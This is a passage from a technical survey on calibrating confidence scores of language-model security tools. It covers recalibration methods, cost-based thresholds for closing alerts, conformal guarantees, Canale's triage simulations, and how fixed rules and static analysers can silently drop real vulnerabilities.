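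*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compares the confidence scores that two frontier models gave their answers to questions about financial documents, with 123 answers per model. GPT-5.6-sol rated every answer between 90 and 100, with an average of 98.5, and was right on 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 rated 97 of its answers at 90 or more and got 95% of them right. The 26 answers it rated lower contained 8 of its 13 errors. A reviewer with limited time could start with those 26, but GPT-5.6-sol's scores give little guidance on which answers to check first. Some of the answers counted as errors may be correct, because a later audit found that the grading software rejected valid alternative wordings.

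Results on general questions vary as widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. On proof problems, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while most other models were badly overconfident in their highest ratings.

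Agents' confidence in their own work can be much further from reality. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks. Telling the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which lends some support to the instructions used in adversarial review.

Hayes and colleagues compared stated confidence with their trained predictor on 1,953 answers from the seven models. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.299 and an AUROC of 0.610, while the predictor had 0.107 and 0.863. They favoured benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% right, so errors were more common than in many real workloads. The predictor's inputs also included which benchmark and model an answer came from, and without that information its AUROC fell to 0.813. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on thirteen models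 that were not in its training data. Semantic entropy, which they tested on Llama 3.1 8B, was close to chance on these hard questions, and more samples did not help. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), simple logistic regression had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.28 higher than semantic entropy on GPT-4.1's answers to each of the four question sets.

A trained predictor is probably the most promising source of confidence scores for a security team, but none of these predictors was trained on security verdicts. The team would need graded cases from its own work to train one.

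### Recalibration

A team with some graded cases can also recalibrate its scores by fitting a function that turns a raw score c into a corrected score ĉ, then applying that function to later verdicts. The three common methods differ in how flexible the function is. Two of them use the log-odds of the score, log(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 at c = 0.5 and grows without limit as c approaches 1.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts back. (This T acts on the finished score and has nothing to do with the sampling temperature.) Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a and adds b. Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the best step function that never decreases. Applied to the invented verdicts, they give:

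| Raw score | Share right | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.3, b = 0.5 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling has only one setting, so correcting the top score pushes the bottom one too low. It also cannot move a score across 0.5. Shen proves that the method must fail when a model always reports more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time. Gemma 3 1B did this on the science questions. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030.

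Isotonic regression fits any rising pattern but needs more data. It also merges scores. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about 5, leaving fewer places to set a cut-off. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found it unstable on small sets of graded cases, while Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons. Platt scaling is a sensible default for a team with about 100 graded verdicts.

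None of these methods can tell apart two cases with the same raw score. In the test by Hayes and colleagues, Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC at 0.610. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why by splitting the Brier score into three parts: unavoidable noise, information missing from the score, and error in the mapping from scores to probabilities. Recalibration reduces only the last. In the paper's example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, and the 20% that are wrong all confuse minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, yet anyone who looked at the questions could predict every failure. A triage model that errs on every alert from one detection rule would look just as well calibrated.

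### When the mix of cases changes

A correction is valid for cases like those used to fit it. Suppose a team fits one on a test set in which half the cases are attacks, so that a score of 0.9 really means a 90% chance of an attack. It then deploys the model where 1% of cases are attacks. If attacks and harmless cases each look the same as before, the odds of an attack at any given score change by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

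9 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.5 / 0.5) = 1/11.

Odds of 1 to 11 are a probability of about 8%, so eleven out of twelve cases with a score of 0.9 are now harmless, even though the model and the correction haven't changed. Calibration results from a test set that is half phishing, such as the one Malik and colleagues used, carry over to a real mailbox no better than the scores in this example.

Statisticians call this label shift, and a team that knows the new base rate can correct for it with the same formula. Under covariate shift, new kinds of cases arrive, but each answer is as likely to be right for a given case as before. The team can give more weight to old graded cases that resemble the new ones, if it has some of every kind. Neither repair works if the meaning of the evidence changes, for example when attackers adopt a tool that only administrators had used. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*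 treats these as separate hypotheses to test, and warns against inferring a change in meaning just because one reweighting method has failed.

The errors can be large even when the model stays the same. Shen found that Qwen2.5-7B needed T = 0.97 on the science questions and T = 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. The first setting leaves a score of 0.95 almost unchanged, and the second lowers it to 0.58. A learned correction can even be worse than none. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method was well calibrated on data like its training data, but did worse than raw token probabilities when it was trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

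The dependable remedy is to refit the correction on newly graded cases after each change of model or workload. With about 100 such cases, Hayes and colleagues reduced their predictor's ECE on four new models from between 0.21 and 0.30 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Security teams will often need more, because if 1% of cases are attacks, a random sample of 100 contains only one on average. Dey and colleagues partly avoid the grading by fitting the correction to a second predictor's estimates on new, ungraded cases. That predictor can be wrong about individual cases as long as its errors cancel out among cases with the same score. The team still needs some graded cases to check whether the correction has helped.

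## Thresholds for acting, abstaining and escalating

Triage software compares a verdict's confidence score with a threshold to decide how to handle an alert. It closes the alert if a "benign" verdict scores high enough, and otherwise sends it to a person. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, R the cost of reviewing it and M the cost of missing an attack. Closing the alert costs pM on average. Reviewing it costs R, if the reviewer always recognises an attack. Closing is therefore worthwhile only when pM < R, or

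p < R / M.

If a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $50,000, closing an alert without review is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is below 0.1%. A well-calibrated model that is 90% confident an alert is benign leaves a 10% chance of an attack, so closing that alert saves $50 but loses $5,000 on average. The model would need to be more than 99.9% confident, and well calibrated at that level, to justify closing it. If reviewers recognise only 80% of attacks, a review is worth less and the limit rises to 0.125%.

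Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a close variant, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. This formula counts the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless, which makes little difference when misses are costly. With the figures above, it gives 0.0999%. In their example, tested on two conventional classifiers, a miss costs ten times as much as a false positive, so the limit is 9.1%. They add a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, on the grounds that the classifier is least certain there. At a limit of 9.1%, those alerts go to a person anyway, so the rule never changes a decision. Alerts just below the cost limit deserve the extra caution instead.

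The p in the rule is the probability that an alert is an attack given the model's verdict, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the model. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 10 attacks among them, reviewing every alert costs $500,000, and so does closing every alert unread. Reviewing only the alerts flagged by a model with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate lowers the average total to about $30,500, mostly from the average of 0.5 attacks the model misses. Only 0.005% of the alerts it closes are attacks, well below the limit. On a test set in which half the alerts are attacks, 4.8% of the alerts closed by the same model would be attacks, which is 48 times the limit.

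If the model closes a share m of attack alerts and a share c of harmless ones, its decision to close an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by m/c, whatever the base rate. Here m/c is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. Closure is strong evidence that an alert is harmless when this ratio is near 0, and no evidence when it is 1.

A model's stated confidence is seldom accurate enough to enforce a 0.1% limit, so a team that wants one has to measure how many of the alerts closed at a given score were attacks.

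### Coverage and error

Selective prediction is the general name for letting a model abstain, whether by a vote or by a score. The share of cases that get a verdict, which was the yield of a vote, is here called coverage. A higher threshold always reduces coverage or leaves it the same. It reduces errors only if wrong verdicts tend to have low scores. The 100 invented verdicts from the previous section show how little a weak score buys:

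| Minimum score | Coverage | Verdicts given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 20% |

Withholding half of the verdicts lowers the error rate by only six percentage points. A score that ranked every right verdict above every wrong one would remove every error at 74% coverage. Recalibration doesn't help here because it doesn't improve the ranking.

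A single error rate also does not distinguish needless reviews from missed attacks. For triage, it is more useful to plot the share of harmless alerts closed against the share of attacks closed, and then assign a monetary value to both. Abstentions also cost money, since each one requires a review. If the analysts cannot review every alert above the cost limit, the team has to raise the threshold on p until they can handle the queue. The team then closes some alerts that are worth reviewing under the cost rule, which is a reasonable argument for hiring another analyst.

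### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold with a proven limit on errors. The scores do not have to be calibrated.

In a simple version for closing alerts, the team has the model score how benign each of n past attacks looks, and closes a new alert only if it scores above all of them. If the next attack is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 attacks is equally likely, it has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of getting the highest score. With 99 past attacks, the chance of closing the alert for the next attack is at most 1%. With 999, the team can set the threshold at the tenth-highest score and keep the same guarantee, so the threshold depends less on one odd case.

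Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, applies the idea to a different triage task, naming the technique behind an alert. Every alert in the tests was a known attack, so the results don't show whether alerts can be closed safely. The six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave a probability to each of a few techniques. A technique's score is one minus its probability, and Li recorded the true technique's score for each of 200 labelled alerts. For a 5% error target, the cut-off is the 191st smallest of these scores. On a new alert, the system keeps every technique that scores at or below the cut-off. It applies the label automatically if exactly one technique remains and escalates otherwise. The true technique scores above the cut-off with a probability of at most 10/201, so the chance of a wrong automatic label is below 5%.

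Exchangeability is a strong assumption in security. It fails when attackers change methods, when the network changes, or when the labelled sample leaves out some kind of attack. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could miss every attack of one rare type and still meet a 1% target overall.

A system can also meet the target by labelling very few alerts. As Li points out, the limit applies to wrong automatic labels as a share of all alerts, which is the share of alerts acted on multiplied by the error rate among them. A system that never acts therefore has a risk of zero. On RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, Gemma-2 9B labelled only 9.9% of alerts, and 36.3% of those labels were wrong. Wrong labels therefore made up 3.6% of all alerts, which is within the 5% target.

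Most of the 18 combinations of model and dataset did much better, and on average the system labelled 83.4% of alerts correctly. But when Li set the threshold for Qwen-3 8B on one dataset and used it on another, the system made no mistakes but labelled only 4.3% of alerts. On one dataset, even relaxing the target from 5% to 20% raised the same model's abstention rate from 1% to 22%, because the new cut-off left many alerts with no technique.

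Li solves this by also requiring a minimum rate of action. If a system acts on at least 80% of alerts and wrongly labels at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%, of its actions are wrong. Any test of automatic closure should also require a minimum rate of action, because a single past attack that the model scored as 0.99 benign would push the simple threshold above 0.99, and the system might then close nothing.

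### How many attacks a test needs

The 1% guarantee from 99 attacks is an average over all the samples a team might have drawn. A team that happens to draw 99 easy attacks will set its threshold too low without knowing it. To be 95% confident that the guarantee holds for the particular system it has built, a team needs more than 99 attacks.

If a system misses at least 1% of attacks, the chance that it catches all of n independent attacks is at most 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so a team needs about 300 attack cases with no misses to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. It needs 473 cases if there is one miss and 628 if there are two. With no misses in n attacks, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. The exact bound is slightly lower for small samples, at 11.3% for 25 attacks and 3.0% for 100.

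All 299 test cases must be attacks. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, a team would have to label about 300,000 live alerts to find that many. Most teams will have to stage attacks instead, and the bound then applies only to attacks like the staged ones. Near-copies add little assurance. Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA on 225 attack alerts, but nearly all came from two detection rules, so they offer much less assurance than 225 varied attacks would. The team must also test on attacks that it did not use to choose the prompt or the threshold.

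The cost rule requires a different sample, because it limits the share of closed alerts that are attacks. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.1%, a team would have to review 2,995 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attack. At $50 per review, that costs about $150,000, as much as three missed attacks.

### Canale's triage experiment

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) contains the fullest test of confidence gates in triage. Canale simulated a company with 200 people, 343 devices and 35 log sources, modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. The simulation included 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real incident. Conventional software combined weak warning signs into a risk score for each person, device or service, and raised an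 alert when the score was high enough.

In a two-day run, this software detected 39 of 73 attacks. Of its 114 alerts that counted towards the results, 65 were related to attacks and 49 were false positives. A language model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and background such as the person's role and usual hours. It labelled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score. A "benign" label with a confidence of 0.7 or more closed the alert.

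Canale counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alert about it. In 59 of the alerts, the model could see at least one event from an attack:

| Set-up | False positives per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 0.7 gate | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, 0.7 gate | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
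| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 0.9 gate and risk rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also missed attacks. At $50 a review, flash-lite saved about $4,000 and missed 17 attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than about $240, or roughly five reviews.

The last row shows a stricter policy, under which the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false positives a day. The published rates imply that roughly a third of the alerts closed under this policy were still related to attacks, although the model's stated confidence that each was benign was at least 90%. Under the cost rule, 90% confidence would have been far too low to close an alert even if it had been accurate.

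When Canale repeated the flash-lite triage at temperature zero, the model gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts, including those from the warm-up period. Its errors at that setting were therefore entirely systematic, and a vote over more runs would have lost the same 17 attacks. Invented evidence did not cause the errors, since no answer cited an event that was missing from the material. Without background information, flash-lite's pipeline caught 21% of all attacks instead of 30%, with no fewer false positives.

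Giving Gemini 4 search tools to find more evidence shifted the balance between missed attacks and false positives, but the model still missed 9 of the 39 attacks and let through 9.3 false positives a day.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale then built a complete pipeline that left fewer decisions to the model. Rare and severe warning signs went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model received only the remaining alerts and could close one only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. The software in the pipeline's earlier stages was also better. It used tuned rules and passed risk between linked people, devices and services, so an attack usually raised several alerts.

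Over three simulated two-day periods, this software detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of them to analysts regardless of the model's output, and whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

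Zero misses in 25 attacks is consistent with a miss rate of up to 11%. On three fresh simulations, generated after the design was final, Gemini 4 erased 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. Canale concludes that the earlier clean result reflected the first three simulations rather than the pipeline. Across all six simulations, the model erased 4 of 48 attacks, or about 8%. This was under 2% of all detected attacks, because the policy had already protected most of them.

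Most of the protection came from parts of the system other than the confidence gate. When Canale replayed the first three simulations without the gate and the risk rule, Gemini 4 erased only four more attacks. The earlier stages had a larger effect. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the simpler alerting software ahead of it and 67% with the better version, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

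A confidence gate can also stop working without anyone noticing. Canale fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to replace Gemini. Every training example gave the confidence as 0.9, and the tuned models stated 0.9 on every answer. All their "benign" verdicts therefore passed the 0.9 gate, and only the risk rule held any back. A model trained for one pass over the examples erased 15 of the 25 attacks it decided. Another, trained for two passes, erased none but let through 10.2 false positives a day. It was safer because it closed fewer alerts, though it still stated 0.9 on every answer.

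Training can also build in the wrong cost rule. Canale also trained the small model by reinforcement learning. Closing an alert earned +1 if it was harmless and −1 if it was an attack, an average of 1 − 2p, where p is the probability of an attack. Sending it to review earned 0 if it was harmless and +0.5 if it was an attack, an average of 0.5p. Closing therefore earned more on average whenever p was below 40%, which is 400 times the limit in the $50 example. In six training runs that left out some attack types, the resulting models closed 43% to 86% of alerts about those types, compared with 36% before reinforcement learning. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it, and making the penalty for closing attacks five times as large had mixed results.

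No threshold in this pipeline could help with attacks that never raised an alert. The earlier software missed 82 of the 209 attacks, and the pipeline found only 17% of the attacks whose types were not used to tune the rules.

### Why other benchmarks look better

Frontier models do far better in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which tests triage on 135 alerts from two public datasets. On the first set of 100, GPT-5 was right on 98% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 96%. On the other 35, they were right on 97.1% and 88.6%, respectively.

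Accuracy figures from tests with different base rates are hard to compare, but the ratio m/c is not affected by the base rate as long as the attacks and the harmless alerts stay the same in kind. The published counts are enough to work it out:

| Test and system | Attacks among alerts | Harmless alerts closed | Attack alerts closed | m/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jajodia and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 91% | 2% | 0.02 |
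| Jajodia and colleagues, GPT-5 | 41% | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 18% | 99% | 3% | 0.03 |
| Tsegai and colleagues, best simple method with GPT-4.1 | 18% | 99.9% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Canale, Gemini 4, 0.7 gate | 57% | 90% | 36% | 0.40 |
| Canale, flash-lite, 0.7 gate | 57% | 92% | 53% | 0.57 |

The base rate alone does not explain the difference. A closure by flash-lite in Canale's simulation cut the odds of an attack by less than half, while a closure by GPT-5 in the other test cut them by about 95%. However, GPT-5 missed three of only 55 attacks in that test, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 13.5%.

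Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. Jajodia and colleagues gave the model a recording of the network traffic around each alert and tools to inspect it. The attacks included port scans, password guessing and attempts to flood a server, which tend to leave obvious traces in the recording. Many attackers in Canale's study used valid accounts and ordinary tools, and the model saw at most 25 shortened log entries. The models also differ, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

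Whether a given ratio is good enough still depends on the base rate. With a limit of 0.1%, GPT-5's ratio would justify closing alerts only where fewer than about 1.8% of them are attacks, and flash-lite's only below about 0.18%. None of the systems in the table would qualify in Canale's queue, where more than half of the alerts were related to attacks. Real queues contain far fewer attacks than Canale's simulations, which had about 49 a day for 200 people, so a real company would lose far fewer. The share lost would be the same if the attacks were equally hard to recognise.

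In the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, the model has to search for the evidence itself, and it can wrongly dismiss an attack when its searches find nothing. One simple method, which alternated between reasoning and searching, dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records, but 98.6% when none did. Together, the five simple methods made 1,148 dismissals after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were of real attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so a dismissal after finding no records was no evidence that the alert was harmless.

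A fixed rule could withhold the verdict in exactly these cases. If a person had reviewed all 1,148, each attack alert recovered would have taken between five and six reviews and cost about $270, at $50 a review.

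## Fixed rules and static analysis as checks

All of a fixed rule's errors are systematic, and each mistake affects every case of the same kind. Tools that scan code with a language model use fixed steps in four ways, and each can fail in either direction:

| Arrangement | What creates a miss | What creates a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules choose what the model reads | They leave out the vulnerable code | They leave out the code that makes a suspicious line harmless |
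| Rules check the form of the answer | An unreadable answer counts as "no vulnerability" | An unreadable answer counts as a finding |
| Static analysis checks the model's finding | It rejects a real finding or has no rule for it | It confirms a false finding |
| The model filters a static analyser's warnings | The model dismisses a real warning | The model keeps a false warning |

### Rules that choose what the model reads

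A scanner usually begins by listing a project's files. It keeps those with a familiar extension such as ".py", splits them into functions, and sends the model the functions that outside input can reach. Suppose the project includes a Python script that contains a flaw and is named "deploy", with no extension. Linux can run it because its first line names the program it needs. The scanner skips it because it doesn't recognise the file type, so the flaw is never sent to the model and the report is empty.

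*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined the source code of 12 open-source scanning tools and mapped 13 points where a fixed step can drop a real vulnerability, before or after the model runs. Six of the 12 tools selected files by extension in at least one mode. An empty report can mean that the code is clean, that the model read the vulnerable code and missed the flaw, or that the flaw never reached the model or the report. The report usually looks the same in each case, and a better model helps only if the vulnerable code reaches it.

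Fixed rules often make most of the decisions. In OpenAnt, one of two tools in the study that Evron helps maintain, these rules remove 96.4% of functions before any model runs. The Pillow scans missed most of the later-disclosed vulnerabilities because the rules had removed the functions containing them.

Evron counts a loss as silent if nothing delivered to the user names the skipped item or includes it in a count of skipped items. A loss is still silent if it appears only in a log file, or if the user sees only a total of seven scanned files instead of eight. The study shows that silent losses happen, but Evron chose the tools as illustrations and did not measure how often such losses occur in real projects. Six of the 13 mechanisms were silent in only one tool each. Maintainers fixed many of the problems before the paper appeared, including those in Evron's own two tools.

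### Checks on the form of an answer

Software must be able to read a verdict to act on it, so pipelines often require a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data in named fields. Suppose the model finds an SQL injection and returns the right file, line and type of flaw, but puts a comma after the last field, which JSON forbids. The parser rejects the reply, the surrounding program substitutes an empty list, and the report shows no vulnerability even though the model correctly identified one.

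Evron found this kind of failure in three of the 12 tools. One accepted a finding only if the reply began with "TRUE", another turned any reply it could not parse into an empty result, and the third required a line marked "Answer:". QASecClaw keeps every warning when the reviewing model's output is malformed, which has the opposite drawback of adding false positives.

A failed format check is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine models and examined failed replies in which the model had wrapped the data in Markdown code fences. Removing the fences made 48.0% of these replies valid, while the rest had another fault. Pipelines commonly send a failed reply back to the model with the error message, but this starts a new run, which may change the verdict as well as the format.

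Many providers can prevent format errors by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark with three possible verdicts, points out that a model constrained in this way always returns a valid label, so even guessing gets about a third of the answers right. If a triage format allows only "malicious" and "benign", a model that has found no evidence must still pick one, so the format should include "unknown". *ExtractBench* (2026) found that enforcing a format sometimes lowered accuracy when models extracted data from long documents.

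A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Policy checks go a little further by comparing the answer with known facts or with limits on what the model may do. They can reject a finding that cites a file that doesn't exist, or a "benign" verdict with a severity of "critical". They can also stop a model from closing alerts above a set risk score, as in Canale's pipeline. However, these checks don't catch a mistaken verdict about a real line of code.

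### Static analysis as a check on a finding

Many static analysers trace data through a program, looking for a path from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where it could do harm. If a model reports that a visitor's input reaches a database query, the analyser may find that path, which supports the finding, or establish that the input never reaches the query, which contradicts it. The analyser may also have no rules for that language or type of flaw, in which case it produces no result. A pipeline that treats the lack of a result as a contradiction will discard real findings.

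This happened in raptor, the other tool that Evron helps maintain. It downgraded findings that only the model supported, and its built-in pre-check handled only C, C++ and Python. A correct finding in PHP therefore disappeared from the results unless another engine or a project-specific rule supported it. Evron confirmed the loss in six runs with gpt-6-astra. Raptor would have reported the same finding if the model had given it the less confident label "suspicious".

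Requiring the model and the analyser to agree limits recall to the flaws both can find. If the model finds 70% of the flaws and the analyser can confirm 60% of those, the report contains 42% of all the flaws. Evron recommends using agreement to rank findings, so that unsupported ones are listed lower but not removed.

*VulnSAGE* (2026) uses the analyser more narrowly, to check the structural facts on which the model's verdict depends. The model must state these facts and judge what the code means. Without the check, the system accepted 14 false alarms as real on the image library libtiff, up from 4.

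### Models that filter an analyser's warnings

The analyser can also run first, with the model deciding which of its warnings to dismiss. *Memoir* (2026) reports that 95.66% of the 865 warnings the analyser CodeQL raised on 120 Java projects were false.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, give an example of a warning that a model can handle well. A program stores a visitor's input under one key of a table and a harmless constant under another, then builds a system command from the constant. CodeQL does not distinguish the keys, so it warns that the visitor controls the command. A model that reads the code can see that the input never reaches the command and dismiss the warning. If the model dismisses a warning about a real vulnerability, however, that vulnerability is missed.

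Xiong and Zhang tested models working as agents on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small artificial Java programs, and on two samples of 50 warnings from real projects. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings from the Chinese company Tencent, 105 of which identified real bugs. The warnings concerned general programming errors, such as division by zero. The best method gave the model the conditions that static analysis had extracted from the code.

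| Test | Model | False warnings removed | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang, artificial Java programs | Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects | GPT-5 | 93% | 67% |
| Xiong and Zhang, real Java projects | DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% |
| Xiong and Zhang, real C and C++ projects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% |
| Du and colleagues, Tencent | Four models from 2024 and 2025 | 94–98% | 12–25% |

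Xiong and Zhang report in their abstract that agents identified up to 93.3% of false warnings on the real Java projects, but the set-up that reached this figure (the GPT-5 row) also dismissed two thirds of the real warnings. The exact share is uncertain because the sample had only 19 real warnings and one person labelled most of it.

Averages also hide large differences between types of flaw. On the artificial programs, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly dismissed 1% of SQL injections but 77% of weak encryption cases and 85% of weak hashing cases, sometimes because it took the warning as only advice on good practice. A team could let such a model filter injection warnings and have a person review the cryptographic ones. More votes would probably not help, since Du and colleagues took the majority of three runs and still lost at least 12% of the real bugs.

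At the base rate in *Memoir*, about 43 of 1,000 warnings would be real. A filter that performed as well as the one in the table's first row would remove roughly 896 of the 957 false warnings and 10 of the real ones, leaving an analyst 94 to read, about a third of them real. Whether the shorter list is worth missing ten real flaws depends on what the analyst would have done with all 1,000 warnings.

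Performance on one set of warnings is a poor guide to performance on another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four new datasets of general code-quality warnings, to rule out memorised answers. The best F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the datasets, and in most cases neither debate between models nor repeated votes helped.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let an analyser decide whether to dismiss a warning, because an analyser can sometimes prove that no input triggers the error, while a model can only argue that none does. Precise analysis of a whole operating-system kernel is impractical, so their system, EVIDENT, has a model write a small program that sets up only the code around the warning. The analyser then works out all the values the variables could take, and EVIDENT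 dismisses the warning only if this rules out the error.

The model can still cause the analyser to miss a bug by writing the wrong program. In one audio driver, the code rejects 64-bit values above 16, then shortens the rest to 32 bits and uses them to fill an array with 16 places. One large negative number passes the check and becomes 17 when shortened. The check looks sufficient, and an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked the bug. If the model's program allowed only inputs from 0 to 16, the analyser would correctly prove that program safe but miss the driver's bug. EVIDENT therefore checks that inputs keep their full range and that the analysis reaches the suspicious line.

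On 200 warnings from Android drivers, EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 removed 102 of 160 false alarms (64%) and none of the 40 real bugs. Methods that let GPT-5.5 decide which warnings to remove were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate because they removed more false alarms, but they also wrongly removed 11 to 18 of the real bugs. With a sample of only 40 bugs, EVIDENT's true loss rate could still be as high as 7%, and 39 of those bugs came from two groups of drivers, so the result may not hold for other code. The analysis also takes about ten minutes per warning.

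Sometimes it is better to repair the analyser itself. It applies fixed rules, so correcting a fault in one rule prevents every false warning that the fault would have caused. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports changes to CodeQL's rules that removed 409 of 500 false warnings. The changed rules kept seven of eight real warnings, but eight is too few to estimate how often such changes remove real ones.

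### Why a model that has seen the result is not an independent check

A model that reads the analyser's result before judging the code may repeat the analyser's mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had judged the code separately.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this effect with pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed. They gave the model each function with notes like those of a static analyser. Some notes were true. The false ones claimed either that a vulnerable function contained the missing check (false assurances) or that a fixed function lacked a check (false alarms). The model could refute the false notes by reading the code. For example, one assurance cited a check on a line that only returned an error value. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of the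 falsehood from the effect of having notes at all.

The study covered 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. True notes barely helped, raising accuracy by about two percentage points over no notes in the two configurations where Liu and Gao tested this. False notes had opposite effects depending on their direction, as the first four configurations show:

| Configuration | Flaws found, true notes | Flaws found, false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes | Fixed functions cleared, false alarms |
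|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances significantly lowered detection for four of seven further models, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

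Accuracy alone can hide deference, because a false alarm cannot push a model much further if it already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

A is zero if the model follows both kinds equally and positive if it follows assurances more. Before running the seven further models, the researchers recorded a prediction that the average would be positive. The average was 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

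Kimi K2.6, the clearest exception, called 79% of functions vulnerable when given true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate. Qwen-plus seemed unaffected in the first test, where it disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, but on a new set of functions false assurances cut its detection rate from 89% to 78%. One test is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe from this effect.

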